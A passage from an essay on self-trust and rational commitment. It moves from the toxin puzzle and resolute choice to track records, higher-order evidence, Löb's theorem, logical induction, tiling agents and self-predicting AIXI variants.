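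The contract also rules out hiring a hypnotist or arranging a penalty for not drinking. Kavka concludes that intentions are only partly under a person's control. He sees them as dispositions to act that depend on reasons for acting, so people can't intend to do something just because the intention would earn them money, much as they can't believe something just because the belief would please them.

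David Gauthier and Edward McClennen reply that drinking is rational. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains their view, a rational person follows the deliberative procedure that best serves her concerns, even if it sometimes requires an act that doesn't serve them best. Someone who carries out plans that she did well to adopt can form the intention to drink and ends up with a million dollars and a day's illness, while someone who always does what is best at the time can't form it and gets nothing. Gauthier and McClennen conclude that rationality requires a person to drink if she did well to adopt the plan.

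The usual objection is that a disposition can be worth having even if the acts it produces are irrational. In Derek Parfit's example, a robber orders a man named Moe to open his safe and threatens to kill Moe's children. Moe realises that the robber will probably shoot them all even if Moe obeys, so he takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, and begs the robber to kill the children because he loves them. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber has nothing to gain by staying. Taking the drug was rational, but that doesn't make what Moe said afterwards rational. Similarly, you may benefit from being the kind of person who drinks toxins even if it isn't rational to drink this one.

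Michael Bratman's appeal to regret, which supports the diner's one-glass policy, leads to a different answer here. Someone who has the million and pours the toxin away will be glad she did. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1998), Bratman accepts that drinking is therefore not rational. His appeal to regret fits most people's intuitions about both cases, but anyone who knows she will reason this way can't form the intention to drink, so she can't get the million.

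The deviation rule also favours not drinking the toxin, because the probability that drinking is pointless is practically 1, however poor your record is in other matters. Even if earlier recipients had won the money when and only when they drank, that would give you no reason to drink once you had checked your account, because you would already know whether you had won. In Kavka's story, you hope for such a correlation and ask a nephew to investigate, but he finds either that there were no earlier recipients or that winners drank less often than losers.

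Gauthier and McClennen therefore can't defend drinking by arguing that human reasoning is unreliable, and need their claim about the best procedure. In ordinary life the two defences of resolute choice often support the same act. The climber may be better off as someone who keeps to her deadlines, and her arguments for breaking them may also tend to be bad.

### Keeping a plan when each step away from it looks reasonable

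Another argument for resolute choice comes from cases where each exception is reasonable but the series of choices turns out badly. The philosopher John Broome discusses Abraham, whom God has told to sacrifice his son Isaac. Suppose obeying God and saving Isaac are such different values that neither option is better, yet they aren't equally good. Then Abraham may reasonably set out for the mountain, and may just as reasonably turn back at its foot. But turning back is worse than never having set out, because he has already damaged Isaac's trust. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who recognises the general pressure to keep to a plan that Bratman describes will avoid this result by choosing one course and staying with it.

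Warren Quinn's self-torturer wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he can move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can't permanently go back down. He can't feel any difference between adjacent settings, so each time he prefers to move up. At the highest settings he would be in excruciating pain, and he would give up all the money to return to zero.

If he scored each step separately, every decision would count as good right up to the end. A useful record has to cover whole series of steps, including how he later felt about the times he reasoned that one more step would do no harm. He could decide in advance to stop at, for example, setting 100, with a million dollars. Setting 101 will look better when he gets there, and he will need to stop anyway.

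Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman think Warren Quinn's self-torturer, who is paid to accept each imperceptible increase in pain, doesn't need a plan for when to stop. They compare him to someone who takes a break from writing an important memo to look at the internet. One more second online will never prevent her from finishing, so no particular second is the right time to stop. She only has to stop at some acceptable point, whether or not she had planned to. They seem right about what rationality requires, but someone who has often missed deadlines this way would do better to set an alarm and obey it.

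### Ethical injunctions

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed timeless decision theory, defended a moral version of such rules in his essay *Ethical Injunctions* (2008). An ethical injunction is a rule against doing something even when it seems like the right thing to do. For example, one should not murder innocent people, even if one has a persuasive argument that doing so would save more lives.

Yudkowsky's reason is that human brains err on such questions in a predictable direction. He suggests that people evolved to conclude, sincerely, that everyone would benefit if they took power or broke the rules, because ancestors who did so tended to have more descendants. If so, a person who finds a persuasive argument for a terrible act has learned less about the act than she thinks, because people often find such arguments persuasive when they are wrong. He thinks that someone who obeys an injunction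 is making the right choice, given how unreliable her reasoning is, rather than choosing to do wrong.

This is the deviation rule with a very large loss. If wrongly breaking an injunction is 100 times as bad as rightly breaking it is good, a person should break it only when her probability of being right is above 100/101, or about 0.99. Nobody can build a personal record that supports such a figure. To be 95 per cent confident that her success rate is above 99 per cent, she would need about 300 successes without a failure, and she can't collect them when the injunction is against murder. She has to rely on what happened when other people acted on similar arguments.

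She should also avoid repeating the calculation each time. Someone who can talk herself into 99.9 per cent certainty that an act is right can also talk herself into believing that it would save a million lives, which would make g very large and the threshold very low. An injunction protects her only if the numbers in the test don't come from the suspect reasoning.

### Which cases belong in the record

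The usefulness of a success rate depends on which cases it counts, which statisticians call the reference class. Suppose the sky was clear at two o'clock on five of the climber's ten earlier climbs, and it was safe to continue on all five. On the other five the sky was cloudy, and it was safe to continue on only two. If the sky is clear today, she has to decide whether to use the rate for all her climbs, seven out of ten, or the rate for clear days, five out of five.

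Five successes don't justify certainty. A common cautious estimate adds one success and one failure to the record before calculating the rate. This gives about 0.86 (6/7) for clear days, above her threshold of 0.83, but about 0.67 (8/12) for all ten climbs, well below it. Her decision therefore depends on how she classifies today.

A reference class can be too narrow or too wide. No past climb happened under exactly today's conditions, so the narrowest class is empty. A class as wide as "times when somebody felt sure" includes both surgeons and drunk drivers. *Epistemic Self-Doubt* gives the example of a witness who saw a murder at close range and is confident that the killer is the third person in the line-up. She then learns that eyewitnesses are generally overconfident, especially if they were under stress. She should probably become less sure, but it isn't obvious by how much, because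 the research covers many people who saw less than she did.

Temptation can also influence which past climbs the climber treats as relevant. On a cloudy day, she could set aside every older climb because she is fitter than last year. She can guard against this by choosing the categories before she needs them. If she wrote at home that clear and cloudy days should count separately, she has a good reason to separate them on the mountain, but she should be suspicious of the distinction if she first thinks of it within sight of the summit.

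### Doubting the doubt

If the climber worries that thin air has affected her reasoning, she has to use that same reasoning to decide whether the worry is justified. The air might also have affected her memory of the diary or her arithmetic, and she could doubt any answer she gives for the same reason.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a doctor who has just diagnosed an embolism when someone points out that she hasn't slept for 36 hours. She should become less confident and check her work. But people also have to judge how credible the evidence of their impairment is. You may ignore a smirking practical joker who tells you that you have taken a hallucinogenic drug, but you shouldn't ignore the same warning from a trusted friend who rarely jokes.

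Such doubts are surprisingly hard to state consistently. Suppose the doctor is more than 99 per cent confident of her diagnosis and knows that she is. She can't also think there is more than a 5 per cent chance that she is this confident and wrong, because then she should be less than 95 per cent confident of the diagnosis.

Andy Egan and Adam Elga conclude that people with evidence that they are unreliable should lower their confidence until it no longer conflicts with that evidence. Their example is a teacher whose memory is getting worse. He might once have been 99 per cent sure that a student was called Sarah, but now he should be only 90 per cent sure. Suppose he then hears someone call her Kate, which is nine times as likely if she isn't Sarah. Starting from 99 per cent, he would still be about 92 per cent sure that she was Sarah, but starting from 90 per cent, he would be only 50 per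 cent sure.

The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that this doesn't explain how he should get from 99 to 90 per cent confidence. He has a good reason to lower his confidence only if he admits that he may be unreliable now. Egan and Elga think he can admit a modest decline like this without a problem, but by the Encyclopedia's argument he can't consistently admit a 10 per cent chance of error while he is still 99 per cent sure of the name. In practice, he could check his guesses against the class register and use his success rate as his confidence.

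Standard probability theory makes it awkward to revise a belief because of one's track record. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Self-Doubt* cites a 1982 result by the statistician Philip Dawid that a forecaster with coherent probabilities must not revise them because of a finite track record, however strongly it suggests that she is miscalibrated. Roush (2009), in *Second guessing*, avoids the problem by rejecting two common assumptions, that a rational person knows her own beliefs perfectly and that she always endorses them. Her framework lets people use evidence about their own reliability to revise a belief, and she argues that it gives them a principled way to know when to stop second-guessing themselves.

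Roush's *Bayesian Re-Calibration* (2017) extends the framework to cases where the evidence about one's reliability is itself uncertain. Such uncertainty need not lead to endless doubt, as a weighted average illustrates. The climber feels 90 per cent sure, but her diary shows a 70 per cent success rate. Suppose she is only 80 per cent sure that she kept the diary properly, and would use her felt confidence if she hadn't. Her estimate is then 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.74.

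She could go on to doubt the 80 per cent, but any weighting of these two figures gives a result between 0.7 and 0.9. The result rises above her threshold only if her trust in the diary falls below one third, so she can stop asking once she is sure her trust is higher than that. She could also do the sum in the valley, where the air is better. She would still have to read her watch correctly on the mountain, but that is much easier than judging whether she has time to reach the summit.

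Acting on some self-doubts is harmful. In *Decision Theory without Luminosity*, Isaacs and Levinstein imagine that Jane is 50 per cent confident that it will rain, but only 50 per cent sure that this is her level of confidence. Someone offers her a bet that pays $2 if her confidence in rain isn't 50 per cent and costs her $1 if it is. By ordinary expected value she should accept, yet she is bound to lose because her confidence is in fact 50 per cent. Isaacs and Levinstein think she should choose based on her actual beliefs and give no weight to her doubts about what they are. This doesn't resolve the climber's doubt, because she knows how confident she is and wonders whether she should be.

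### What a fixed rule gives up

The climber may have reasoned well at two o'clock, in which case turning back because of her record means missing a summit she could have reached safely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* raises the possibility that two standards conflict in such cases. In its example, Aisha has good evidence for a conclusion but learns that she may be short of oxygen. One standard might require her to believe the conclusion and the other to suspend judgement.

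González de Prado argues in *Dispossessing Defeat* that caution in such a case isn't a failure to respond properly to one's reasons, even if those reasons were good all along. That seems right for someone who can't tell from the inside whether she is impaired. But missing the summit is still a loss, and she should count it when she chooses her policy.

On the ten climbs in her diary, always turning back at the deadline would have meant missing seven safe summits, worth 14 in total, and avoiding three nights on the mountain, a total loss of 30. The deadline is therefore 16 better than always going on, but 14 worse than perfect judgement about when to make an exception. A more detailed rule might recover some of that 14. Suppose she allowed herself another hour if the sky was clear and she had a headlamp. If this had let her continue on five of the seven safe days and none of the dangerous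 ones, she would have gained 10. If it had also let her continue on one dangerous day, she would have gained nothing, because one night on the mountain cancels the gain from five summits.

If she always obeys the deadline, she may stop learning whether her judgement has improved. She can still test it by writing down at two o'clock how sure she is that she could go on, and later asking climbers who continued what happened to them.

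A record can also justify relaxing a rule. If continuing would have been safe on 95 of the last 100 climbs when a climber felt only 70 per cent sure, she has been too cautious. The next time she feels 70 per cent sure, she should go on, because 95 per cent exceeds her threshold of 83 per cent. Similarly, someone who tests every meal for poison may find his worry reason enough for one more test each time, but if a thousand tests have found nothing, he should trust that record over the worry and eat.

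## The limits of proving one's own reasoning sound

Someone who takes another week to think about a job offer is relying on reasoning she hasn't done yet. She needs the week because she can't be sure what she will conclude. *Vingean reflection*, an online encyclopedia article, gives the example of a chess player that can't predict its further thoughts, but wouldn't spend another minute thinking if it expected those thoughts to aim at losing. It trusts its reasoning without being able to predict the conclusion. The professor had the reverse problem. He correctly predicted that he would find the book not worth his time, but didn't know whether his reasons would be any good.

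The climber judges her reasoning by her diary, which can only show how often she was right. A proof that her reasoning always leads to the truth would be much better. AI researchers became interested in such proofs because a program that rewrites itself has to decide whether to trust the next version.

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, an online essay, describes the usual setup. Program A builds program B to achieve some goal, and B may act only after proving that its action will achieve the goal. A doesn't know which action B will choose, so it can't check B's proof in advance and needs a general rule that whatever B proves is true. If B uses the same logic as A, A has to prove that its own logic is reliable.

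### Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal system, meaning a set of axioms together with rules for deriving sentences from them. Suppose T includes Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Numbers can encode sentences and proofs, so T can express claims about what T itself can prove. Write T ⊢ φ for "T proves φ", and □φ for the sentence inside T that expresses "φ is provable in T". In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that

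if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

In words, if a system proves "if φ is provable, then φ", it proves φ.

The proof uses a sentence ψ that refers to its own provability. In T, ψ is equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ".

1. Suppose ψ is provable. Then T proves "if ψ is provable, then φ", because ψ is equivalent to that. T can also confirm that ψ is provable, so it proves φ.
2. T can follow this argument, so it proves that if ψ is provable, φ is provable.
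3. By assumption, T proves that if φ is provable, φ is true. So T proves that if ψ is provable, φ is true.
4. That conclusion is equivalent to ψ, so T has now proved ψ.
5. T can confirm that it has proved ψ. By step 3, it then proves φ.

It follows quickly that a consistent system can't adopt the general rule that whatever it proves is true:

1. Suppose T proves □φ → φ for every sentence φ.
2. One of these sentences is 0 = 1, so T proves □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1.
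3. By Löb's theorem, T proves 0 = 1, so T is inconsistent.

The sentence in step 2 means that T never proves 0 = 1, or equivalently that T is consistent. So a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, as Kurt Gödel had already shown.

A narrower rule that covers only sentences of the form "this action achieves the goal" would not solve the problem. If A could prove the rule for every such sentence, then by Löb's theorem A could prove every such sentence, including those about actions that fail.

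### Successors with weaker systems

A system can prove that a weaker one is reliable. Call Peano arithmetic T0, and let T1 be T0 plus the rule that whatever T0 proves is true. Let T2 be T1 plus the same rule for T1, and so on. An agent that reasons with T3 can approve a successor that uses T2, which can approve one that uses T1. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, showed that under the straightforward design, each agent can trust only a successor that uses a strictly weaker system. An agent that started with T1000 and replaced itself daily would reach T0 in less than three years.

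Real agents have limited time and memory, but these limits don't by themselves exempt them from Löb's theorem. Critch (2016) proved a version of the theorem for agents with limited resources in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*.

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* objects that people reason every day without proving that their logic is sound. They believe it is, and revise that belief if their conclusions turn out false. The essay recommends that an agent do the same, holding this belief outside its formal logic. Agent A can then accept any proof B produces in that logic.

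A commenter replies that this only moves the problem to a larger system, made up of the original logic plus the belief that it is sound. The agent has no belief that this larger system is sound, so it can trust an agent that uses the original logic alone, but not one that reasons exactly as it does. The author answers that A needs to trust only B's proofs, not B's beliefs about them. That would be enough if B only produced proofs in the original logic, but B may also have to approve a successor, and then its beliefs about which proofs to accept affect what it does. The essay does not describe an agent that acts on the essay's proposal, so it is hard to tell whether one would escape the decline.

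An agent can also trust its successors too readily. Suppose the professor has to write his review eventually, and each morning he may put it off if he can show that he will write it on a later day. If he always trusts the reasoning he will do tomorrow, he can put the review off today because tomorrow he will either write it or show that he will write it later. He can do this every day and never write it. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, call this the procrastination paradox. According to *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, an online essay, researchers have found constructions that avoid both this paradox and the decline into weaker systems, but they don't consider these constructions definitive.

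### Continue, quit or explode

*a simple model of the loebstacle*, another online post, shows how much can depend on the details of an agent's design. A series of agents A1, A2, A3 and so on take turns. Each can quit, explode or continue:

- If agent n quits, its payoff is 0.
- If it explodes, its payoff is −10.
- If it continues, its payoff is 2^(−n) plus the payoff of the next agent.

If every agent continues, agent n's payoff is 2^(−n) + 2^(−n−1) + …, which adds up to 2^(1−n), or 1 for the first agent. If the first agent continues and the second explodes, the first gets 0.5 − 10 = −9.5. So each agent should continue unless a later one will explode.

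The agents choose by searching for proofs in Peano arithmetic. Each has a list of claims of the form "this action yields at least u", ordered from highest u to lowest. It takes the action in the first claim it can prove.

In one version, agent n checks some value of u above −9 but no higher than 0, and the next agent begins its list with the claim that exploding yields more than −10. The claim is false, so if arithmetic is consistent, the next agent can't prove it and won't explode. But if arithmetic were inconsistent, the next agent could prove anything, including this claim, and would explode.

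To prove that the next agent won't explode, agent n would therefore have to prove that arithmetic is consistent, and by Gödel's result it can't. It also can't prove that continuing yields more than −9. It can prove that quitting yields 0, so it quits. If all the agents reason this way, the first misses the 0.5 it would have received if it had continued and the second had quit.

Agent n has no evidence that its successor will do anything foolish. It quits only because it can't prove that the successor won't, whereas the professor declines the review because his record shows that he often fails.

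In the other version, each agent n begins with the claim that continuing pays at least some amount below 2^(1−n). The first agent, for example, might check whether continuing pays at least 0.9. Let φ be the sentence "every agent continues".

1. Suppose φ is provable.
2. Then arithmetic also proves that continuing pays each agent the amount it checks first.
3. Each agent finds this proof and continues, so φ is true.
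4. Arithmetic can reproduce steps 1 to 3, so it proves □φ → φ.
5. By Löb's theorem, it proves φ. Every agent continues.

Here Löb's theorem lets the agents cooperate without any of them having to prove that arithmetic is consistent. The argument still works if an agent first checks a claim about quitting, provided the value in the claim is small enough, because quitting by mistake would do its predecessor little harm. It fails if an agent has to check a claim about exploding before the right claim about continuing. The agents have the same options and payoffs in both versions, so their success depends on the order in which they search. The post sensibly concludes that this isn't a robust basis for self-trust.

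### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can also go wrong by proving things about its own current choice. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and cares only about money. It spends a long time searching for proofs of what each choice would pay. If it proves that taking the $5 pays more, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10.

An agent choosing between $5 and $10 should take the $10. Let φ be the sentence "If the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0."

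1. Suppose φ is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.
2. It gets $5, so the first half of φ is true.
3. The second half is true as well, since the agent doesn't take the $10. In standard logic, an "if" sentence counts as true whenever its first part is false.
4. So if φ is provable, φ is true. The agent's system can prove this too.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system proves φ. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

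Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Every step is valid, but the claim that taking the $10 pays nothing is true only because the agent doesn't take it, so it doesn't show what the agent would have received by taking the $10.

Using probabilities doesn't remove the difficulty. To calculate the expected value of taking the $10, the agent has to divide by the probability that it takes the $10. If it is certain that it won't take the $10, it has to divide by zero. This problem wouldn't arise if Levi is right that deliberation crowds out prediction, because the agent would have no such probability while it is choosing. But a program that can read its own code may be able to work out what it will do.

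One remedy is for the agent to search for short proofs first and act on whichever comparison it proves. In the simple case, the agent quickly proves that taking the $5 yields $5 and taking the $10 yields $10, so it takes the $10. But in a complicated situation, a proof that works out what each choice actually yields can be long, while a spurious proof stays short because it skips the complications.

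Another approach is to make the agent slightly uncertain about what it will do, for example because its hardware might fail. The agent then no longer divides by zero, but it may draw absurd conclusions about the alternatives. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that nearly always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be disastrous because it would then be malfunctioning. If it goes left for that reason, it has learned nothing about the path on the right.

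The agent could instead try each action now and then, a method called epsilon-exploration. If it takes the $10 often enough, it will learn that the $10 is worth having. This is the most convincing of the three remedies when choices recur and do little harm. An agent that already prefers the $10 and takes the $5 once in a hundred rounds loses only 5 cents a round on average.

Exploration does much more harm in the exploding game. Suppose each agent explodes 1 per cent of the time to see what happens. For the fifth agent, the future gains from continuing add up to at most 0.0625, but the risk that the next agent explodes carries an expected loss of 0.1. The fifth agent should therefore quit, and this time its distrust is justified. Random trials can also mislead. If the professor accepted invitations by tossing a coin, he would learn how often he writes reviews he accepted by chance, which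 may differ from how often he writes those he chose to accept.

*On decision-prediction fixed points*, a short online post, points out that Löb's theorem also limits what an agent can prove about self-fulfilling beliefs. Suppose a dieter could prove both that she would keep to her diet if she proved she would, and that she would break it if she proved she would. By Löb's theorem, she could then prove that she will keep to it and also that she will break it, which is a contradiction. In Ainslie's account of willpower, a hopeful forecast and a gloomy one can each confirm themselves without contradiction, because his dieter relies on probabilities, which leave room for either result.

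### Trusting one's later probabilities

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent that reasons with probabilities might therefore be able to trust its later reasoning to a high degree without proving it sound.

The best-developed theory of this kind is *Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant and colleagues. A logical inductor is a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them each day, while a slower process searches for proofs. Its probabilities act as prices for shares that pay $1 if a statement is true, so at a probability of 50 per cent the inductor will buy or sell a share for 50 cents. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) explain the single requirement in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*.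 Roughly, no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited loss. They proved that a program can meet this requirement.

To meet it, the inductor has to learn from patterns. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to G. H. Hardy checking the conjectures of Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often gave no proofs. Once Hardy has verified enough of them, he begins to trust new ones whose proofs are far too long for him to check. The climber uses her diary in the same way.

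The inductor can learn to trust Peano arithmetic without proving that it is consistent. For each number n, there is a statement that Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction up to n characters long. If arithmetic is consistent, each of these statements is provable, since one could in principle check every proof up to that length. For large enough n, the inductor assigns the nth statement a probability close to 1 by day n, long before anyone could finish checking.

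Its trust in its own later beliefs takes a similar form. Let P_n be its probability today and P_m its probability on some later day. Roughly, the theorem on self-trust is that

P_n(φ | P_m(φ) > 0.95) ≥ 0.95, approximately, once n is large.

An inductor now assigns φ a probability of at least about 95 per cent, on the supposition that it will later assign φ a probability above 95 per cent. This closely resembles van Fraassen's reflection principle. The justification is close to his earlier argument about Pierino and the marbles, because an inductor that kept failing to account for where its prices were heading would let a trader buy cheaply today and sell at a profit later.

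Sentences about the inductor's own probabilities are a difficult case for the theorem. Let φ be the sentence "the probability of φ on day m will be below 50 per cent". On the assumption that this probability will be above 50 per cent, the inductor should treat φ as false, not as probably true. *Logical Induction* handles this by softening the condition, so that a later probability just above the threshold counts only slightly as being above it. The inductor's probability for such a sentence settles very close to 50 per cent.

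The main weakness of these guarantees is that they apply only in the long run. For any margin of error, the inductor eventually stays within it, but the theory doesn't limit how long this takes. The inductor's early probabilities can be almost arbitrary, and an agent that has to choose now can't tell from the theorem whether its probabilities are good yet.

A good reasoner's record can look bad for a long time. Suppose mathematical statements come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where the statements in each group are either all true or all false, and nobody can predict which. The right probability for each statement is 50 per cent. But after a group of a billion statements has turned out true, a reasoner who gave each of them 50 per cent will seem badly calibrated. The climber's diary has the same problem if all ten of her climbs were in one week of settled weather.

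This kind of self-trust also covers only beliefs. A logical inductor can rely on its later probability that the review is worth writing, but the theorem doesn't imply that an agent using those probabilities will write it.

### When an agent would leave its later self alone

Demski and colleagues study choices directly, and say an agent trusts its later self if it doesn't prefer to modify that self when given the chance. By this definition, the professor who leaves a deposit with a colleague doesn't trust himself, because he is willing to pay to change what he will do. An agent's properties "tile" if earlier versions of the agent trust later ones to keep them, so that the same pattern repeats over time.

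Causal decision theory doesn't tile, because a causal theorist who expects to face Newcomb's problem, and knows that the predictor hasn't examined her yet, would want to turn herself into someone who takes only the closed box. Demski and colleagues therefore use updateless decision theory, which the computer engineer Wei Dai introduced in 2009. It recommends the act an agent would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it was in.

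In one example, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $10. On tails, it gives you $100 if you would have paid on heads. Once you have seen heads, causal and evidential theorists both tell you to keep your money. But before the toss, being someone who pays has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45, so updateless theorists tell you to pay. An updateless agent would pay without having to bind itself in advance.

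The simplest theorem from Demski and colleagues concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, covering every situation it might face. Suppose one policy is to rewire its circuits and then behave differently. Another is to pretend to rewire them and then behave as the rewired agent would. If payoffs depend only on behaviour, the two policies are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent has settled everything in advance and has no later reasoning to trust. They want a result that allows for agents that can't predict their own later actions.

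An agent that chooses one act at a time is more realistic, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice. It is told which press it is on, but its memory of the first is erased before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the chance that it presses green the other time is less than one in three, pressing red has the higher expected payoff. If it reasons this way both times, it gets $5 instead of $10, so it would gain by changing how it chooses.

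Demski and colleagues can rule out this problem by assuming that whenever a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each act in that policy also looks at least as good to the agent. They then prove that the agent doesn't prefer to modify itself. But the proof depends almost entirely on that assumption, and they call it "bold and unjustifiable" to suppose that the agent simply believes its own decisions are good.

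Their best theorem gives the agent a reason for its trust. It knows that it will choose later by the same rule it uses now, though not which act the rule will select. The theorem also requires that:

- a modification changes the agent's response to only one situation and can't force further modifications;
- changing a response in advance is worth exactly as much as giving that response anyway;
- the later choice that looks best by itself is also best in combination with the present one; and
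- the agent's estimate of how good its later choice will be is at least as high as if it already knew which act was best.

Demski and colleagues compare the last condition to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They admit that it comes close to assuming away the uncertainty they wanted to allow. *Tiling Without Omniscience*, a set of follow-up notes, relaxes the condition by allowing the estimate to be too low by some amount. The error doesn't grow over the course of the proof, so if the estimate is at most 0.5 too low, the agent will rate modifying itself at most 0.5 better than leaving itself alone. According to the notes, the agent may still never trust itself completely, because the error may never disappear.

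None of this would justify the professor giving up his deposit. He can't assume he will choose next month by the rule he uses today, because the review will seem more of a chore by then. The theorem describes an agent whose values and way of choosing stay the same, and the professor's record is good evidence that his change.

Demski and colleagues only sketch their proofs and have not yet combined them with logical induction. An updateless agent does what it would have committed to at the start, but a logical inductor's beliefs at the start are nearly arbitrary. An agent that combined the two might therefore stick to commitments based on its least reliable beliefs. Demski and colleagues want such an agent to use what it has worked out since then unless it has a good reason not to, and they conjecture that some further conditions on its beliefs would make this possible.

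## Agents built to predict their own actions instead of planning them

Demski and colleagues looked for an agent that can trust its later choices without knowing what they will be. Other researchers give the agent a model of its own behaviour, which it learns by observing what it does. They start from AIXI, an idealised agent without such a model that Marcus Hutter described in 2000.

### AIXI and Self-AIXI

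On each turn, AIXI takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward. It isn't told which environment it is in, so it considers every environment that a computer program could simulate. It gives more weight to environments with shorter programs and updates the weights by Bayes' theorem after each observation and reward. No computer could carry out the full calculation, but theorists use AIXI as a standard for judging other agents.

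Let h be the history so far and a an action that AIXI could take now. AIXI takes the action with the highest value of

Q\*(h, a) = E[r + γ × max_b Q\*(h′, b)].

E is the expected value given AIXI's beliefs about its environment, r is the reward that follows a, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and h′ is the history after this turn. max_b takes the highest value among the actions b that AIXI could take on the next turn. The same formula gives the value of b, so AIXI assumes it will take the best action on every later turn.

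In 2023, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, proposed an agent called Self-AIXI that drops this assumption. It takes the action with the highest value of

Q^ζ(h, a) = E[r + γ × Σ_b ζ(b | h′) × Q^ζ(h′, b)].

The self-model ζ gives the probability that the agent will take each action b after the history h′. Self-AIXI picks the best current action by averaging over the actions it predicts it will take on later turns. To learn ζ, it starts with many possible policies, each a complete rule for choosing actions, and gives more weight to those that predict its actions well. The woman in Bénabou and Tirole's model learns about her willpower in much the same way.

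Catt and colleagues wanted to avoid repeating a computationally demanding search on every turn. Game-playing programs such as MuZero already learn to predict the moves their own search will recommend, and Self-AIXI entirely replaces the search with prediction. In experiments with simplified versions of the two agents that a computer can run, Self-AIXI did better than AIXI in three environments and equally well in two.

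AIXI chooses naively, picking the plan that looks best now and assuming it will follow it. This is usually harmless because its preferences don't shift, so it will still want to carry out the plan later. Self-AIXI makes a sophisticated choice, picking its current action based on a prediction of its later ones. Wyeth (2025) remarks in *Unbounded Embedded Agency* that for AIXI, deliberation crowds out prediction, meaning that AIXI assigns no probabilities to the actions it is choosing between. Levi thought people could still predict their later choices, but AIXI has no probabilities for its later actions either.

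### Sink or swim

Wyeth gives an example of how self-prediction can go wrong, crediting it to a researcher who writes as Diffractor. An agent on an island wants to reach another island. It swims very well, but once in the water it could also choose to drown. Suppose staying is worth 0, reaching the other island 10, and drowning −100.

AIXI compares the choices it would have in the water and assumes it will take the better one. It therefore values jumping at 10, so it jumps and swims across.

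Self-AIXI uses the probability p that it will swim if it jumps. Jumping has an expected value of 10p − 100(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 100/110, or about 0.909, the follow-through threshold for these payoffs. If p is 0.8, jumping is worth 8 − 20 = −12, so the agent stays.

Yet it would certainly swim if it jumped, because in the water it would compare 10 with −100. It doesn't trust itself to swim, and staying ashore gives it no evidence to correct the mistake. Suppose its self-model gives a weight of 0.8 to "stay on land, swim in water" and 0.2 to "stay on land, sink in water". Both policies predict its behaviour on the island perfectly, so after a thousand turns ashore the weights are still 0.8 and 0.2.

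The television viewer in Thoma's example could predict what she would do after one episode from what she would prefer at that point. Self-AIXI can make a similar prediction only if its self-model includes a general policy such as "always take the action that looks best". Its experience on land supports this policy, but it supports "on land, take the action that looks best, and in water, act at random" equally well.

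A preference for simple policies can break the tie. Suppose these are the only two policies, and each extra binary digit needed to describe a policy halves its initial weight. If the exception for water takes four extra digits, the general policy starts with 16 times the weight of the other. The agent then gives itself about a 0.97 chance of swimming, and jumps. If the exception takes only two, the ratio is 4 to 1, the chance is 0.9, and the agent stays. Whether it crosses would depend on how many digits the exception takes in the programming language used to describe the policies.

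### The robot in the radioactive room

AIXI's confidence causes trouble when something interferes with its actions. Wyeth gives an example, suggested by Samuel Alexander, of a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. Radiation in some rooms can flip bits in the robot's memory and make it misbehave.

Suppose cleaning a room is worth 10 to a robot, breaking equipment there is worth −40, and staying outside is worth 0. In one room, radiation makes the robot break something on 30 per cent of visits, so going in is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5 on average. But a robot that chooses as AIXI does values each visit at 10, because it plans not to break anything. After every accident, it makes the same plan and goes back in.

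A self-predictor can learn to stay out. It should do so when its chance of behaving properly is below 40/50, or 0.8. Suppose it starts as confident as if it had behaved properly on 9 of 10 earlier visits. If it then misbehaves on 3 of the next 10, its estimate falls to 16/20, exactly the threshold. If it misbehaves again on the next visit, the estimate falls to 16/21, or about 0.76, and it stops going in.

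Wyeth and Hutter also devised a modified planner, "hardened AIXI". On each turn, it recomputes what it meant to do on every earlier turn. If it meant to lift a container but dropped it, it can treat the drop as caused by its environment. It can then predict further drops without modeling its own choices.

Hardened AIXI can also correct for some faults that a self-predictor can't. If a fault always swaps left and right, hardened AIXI can learn to choose right when it wants to go left. Wyeth's self-predicting agent, self-reflective AIXI, keeps choosing left. He considers this fairly reasonable, since a theory of choice should identify the action an agent wants to take if it has control. But the agent still goes the wrong way, whereas a person whose steering wheel worked backwards would soon learn to compensate.

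An agent can also combine planning with self-prediction. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) define agents that plan their next k actions and predict the rest. With k = 2, the agent on the island plans both the jump and what it does in the water, so it crosses.

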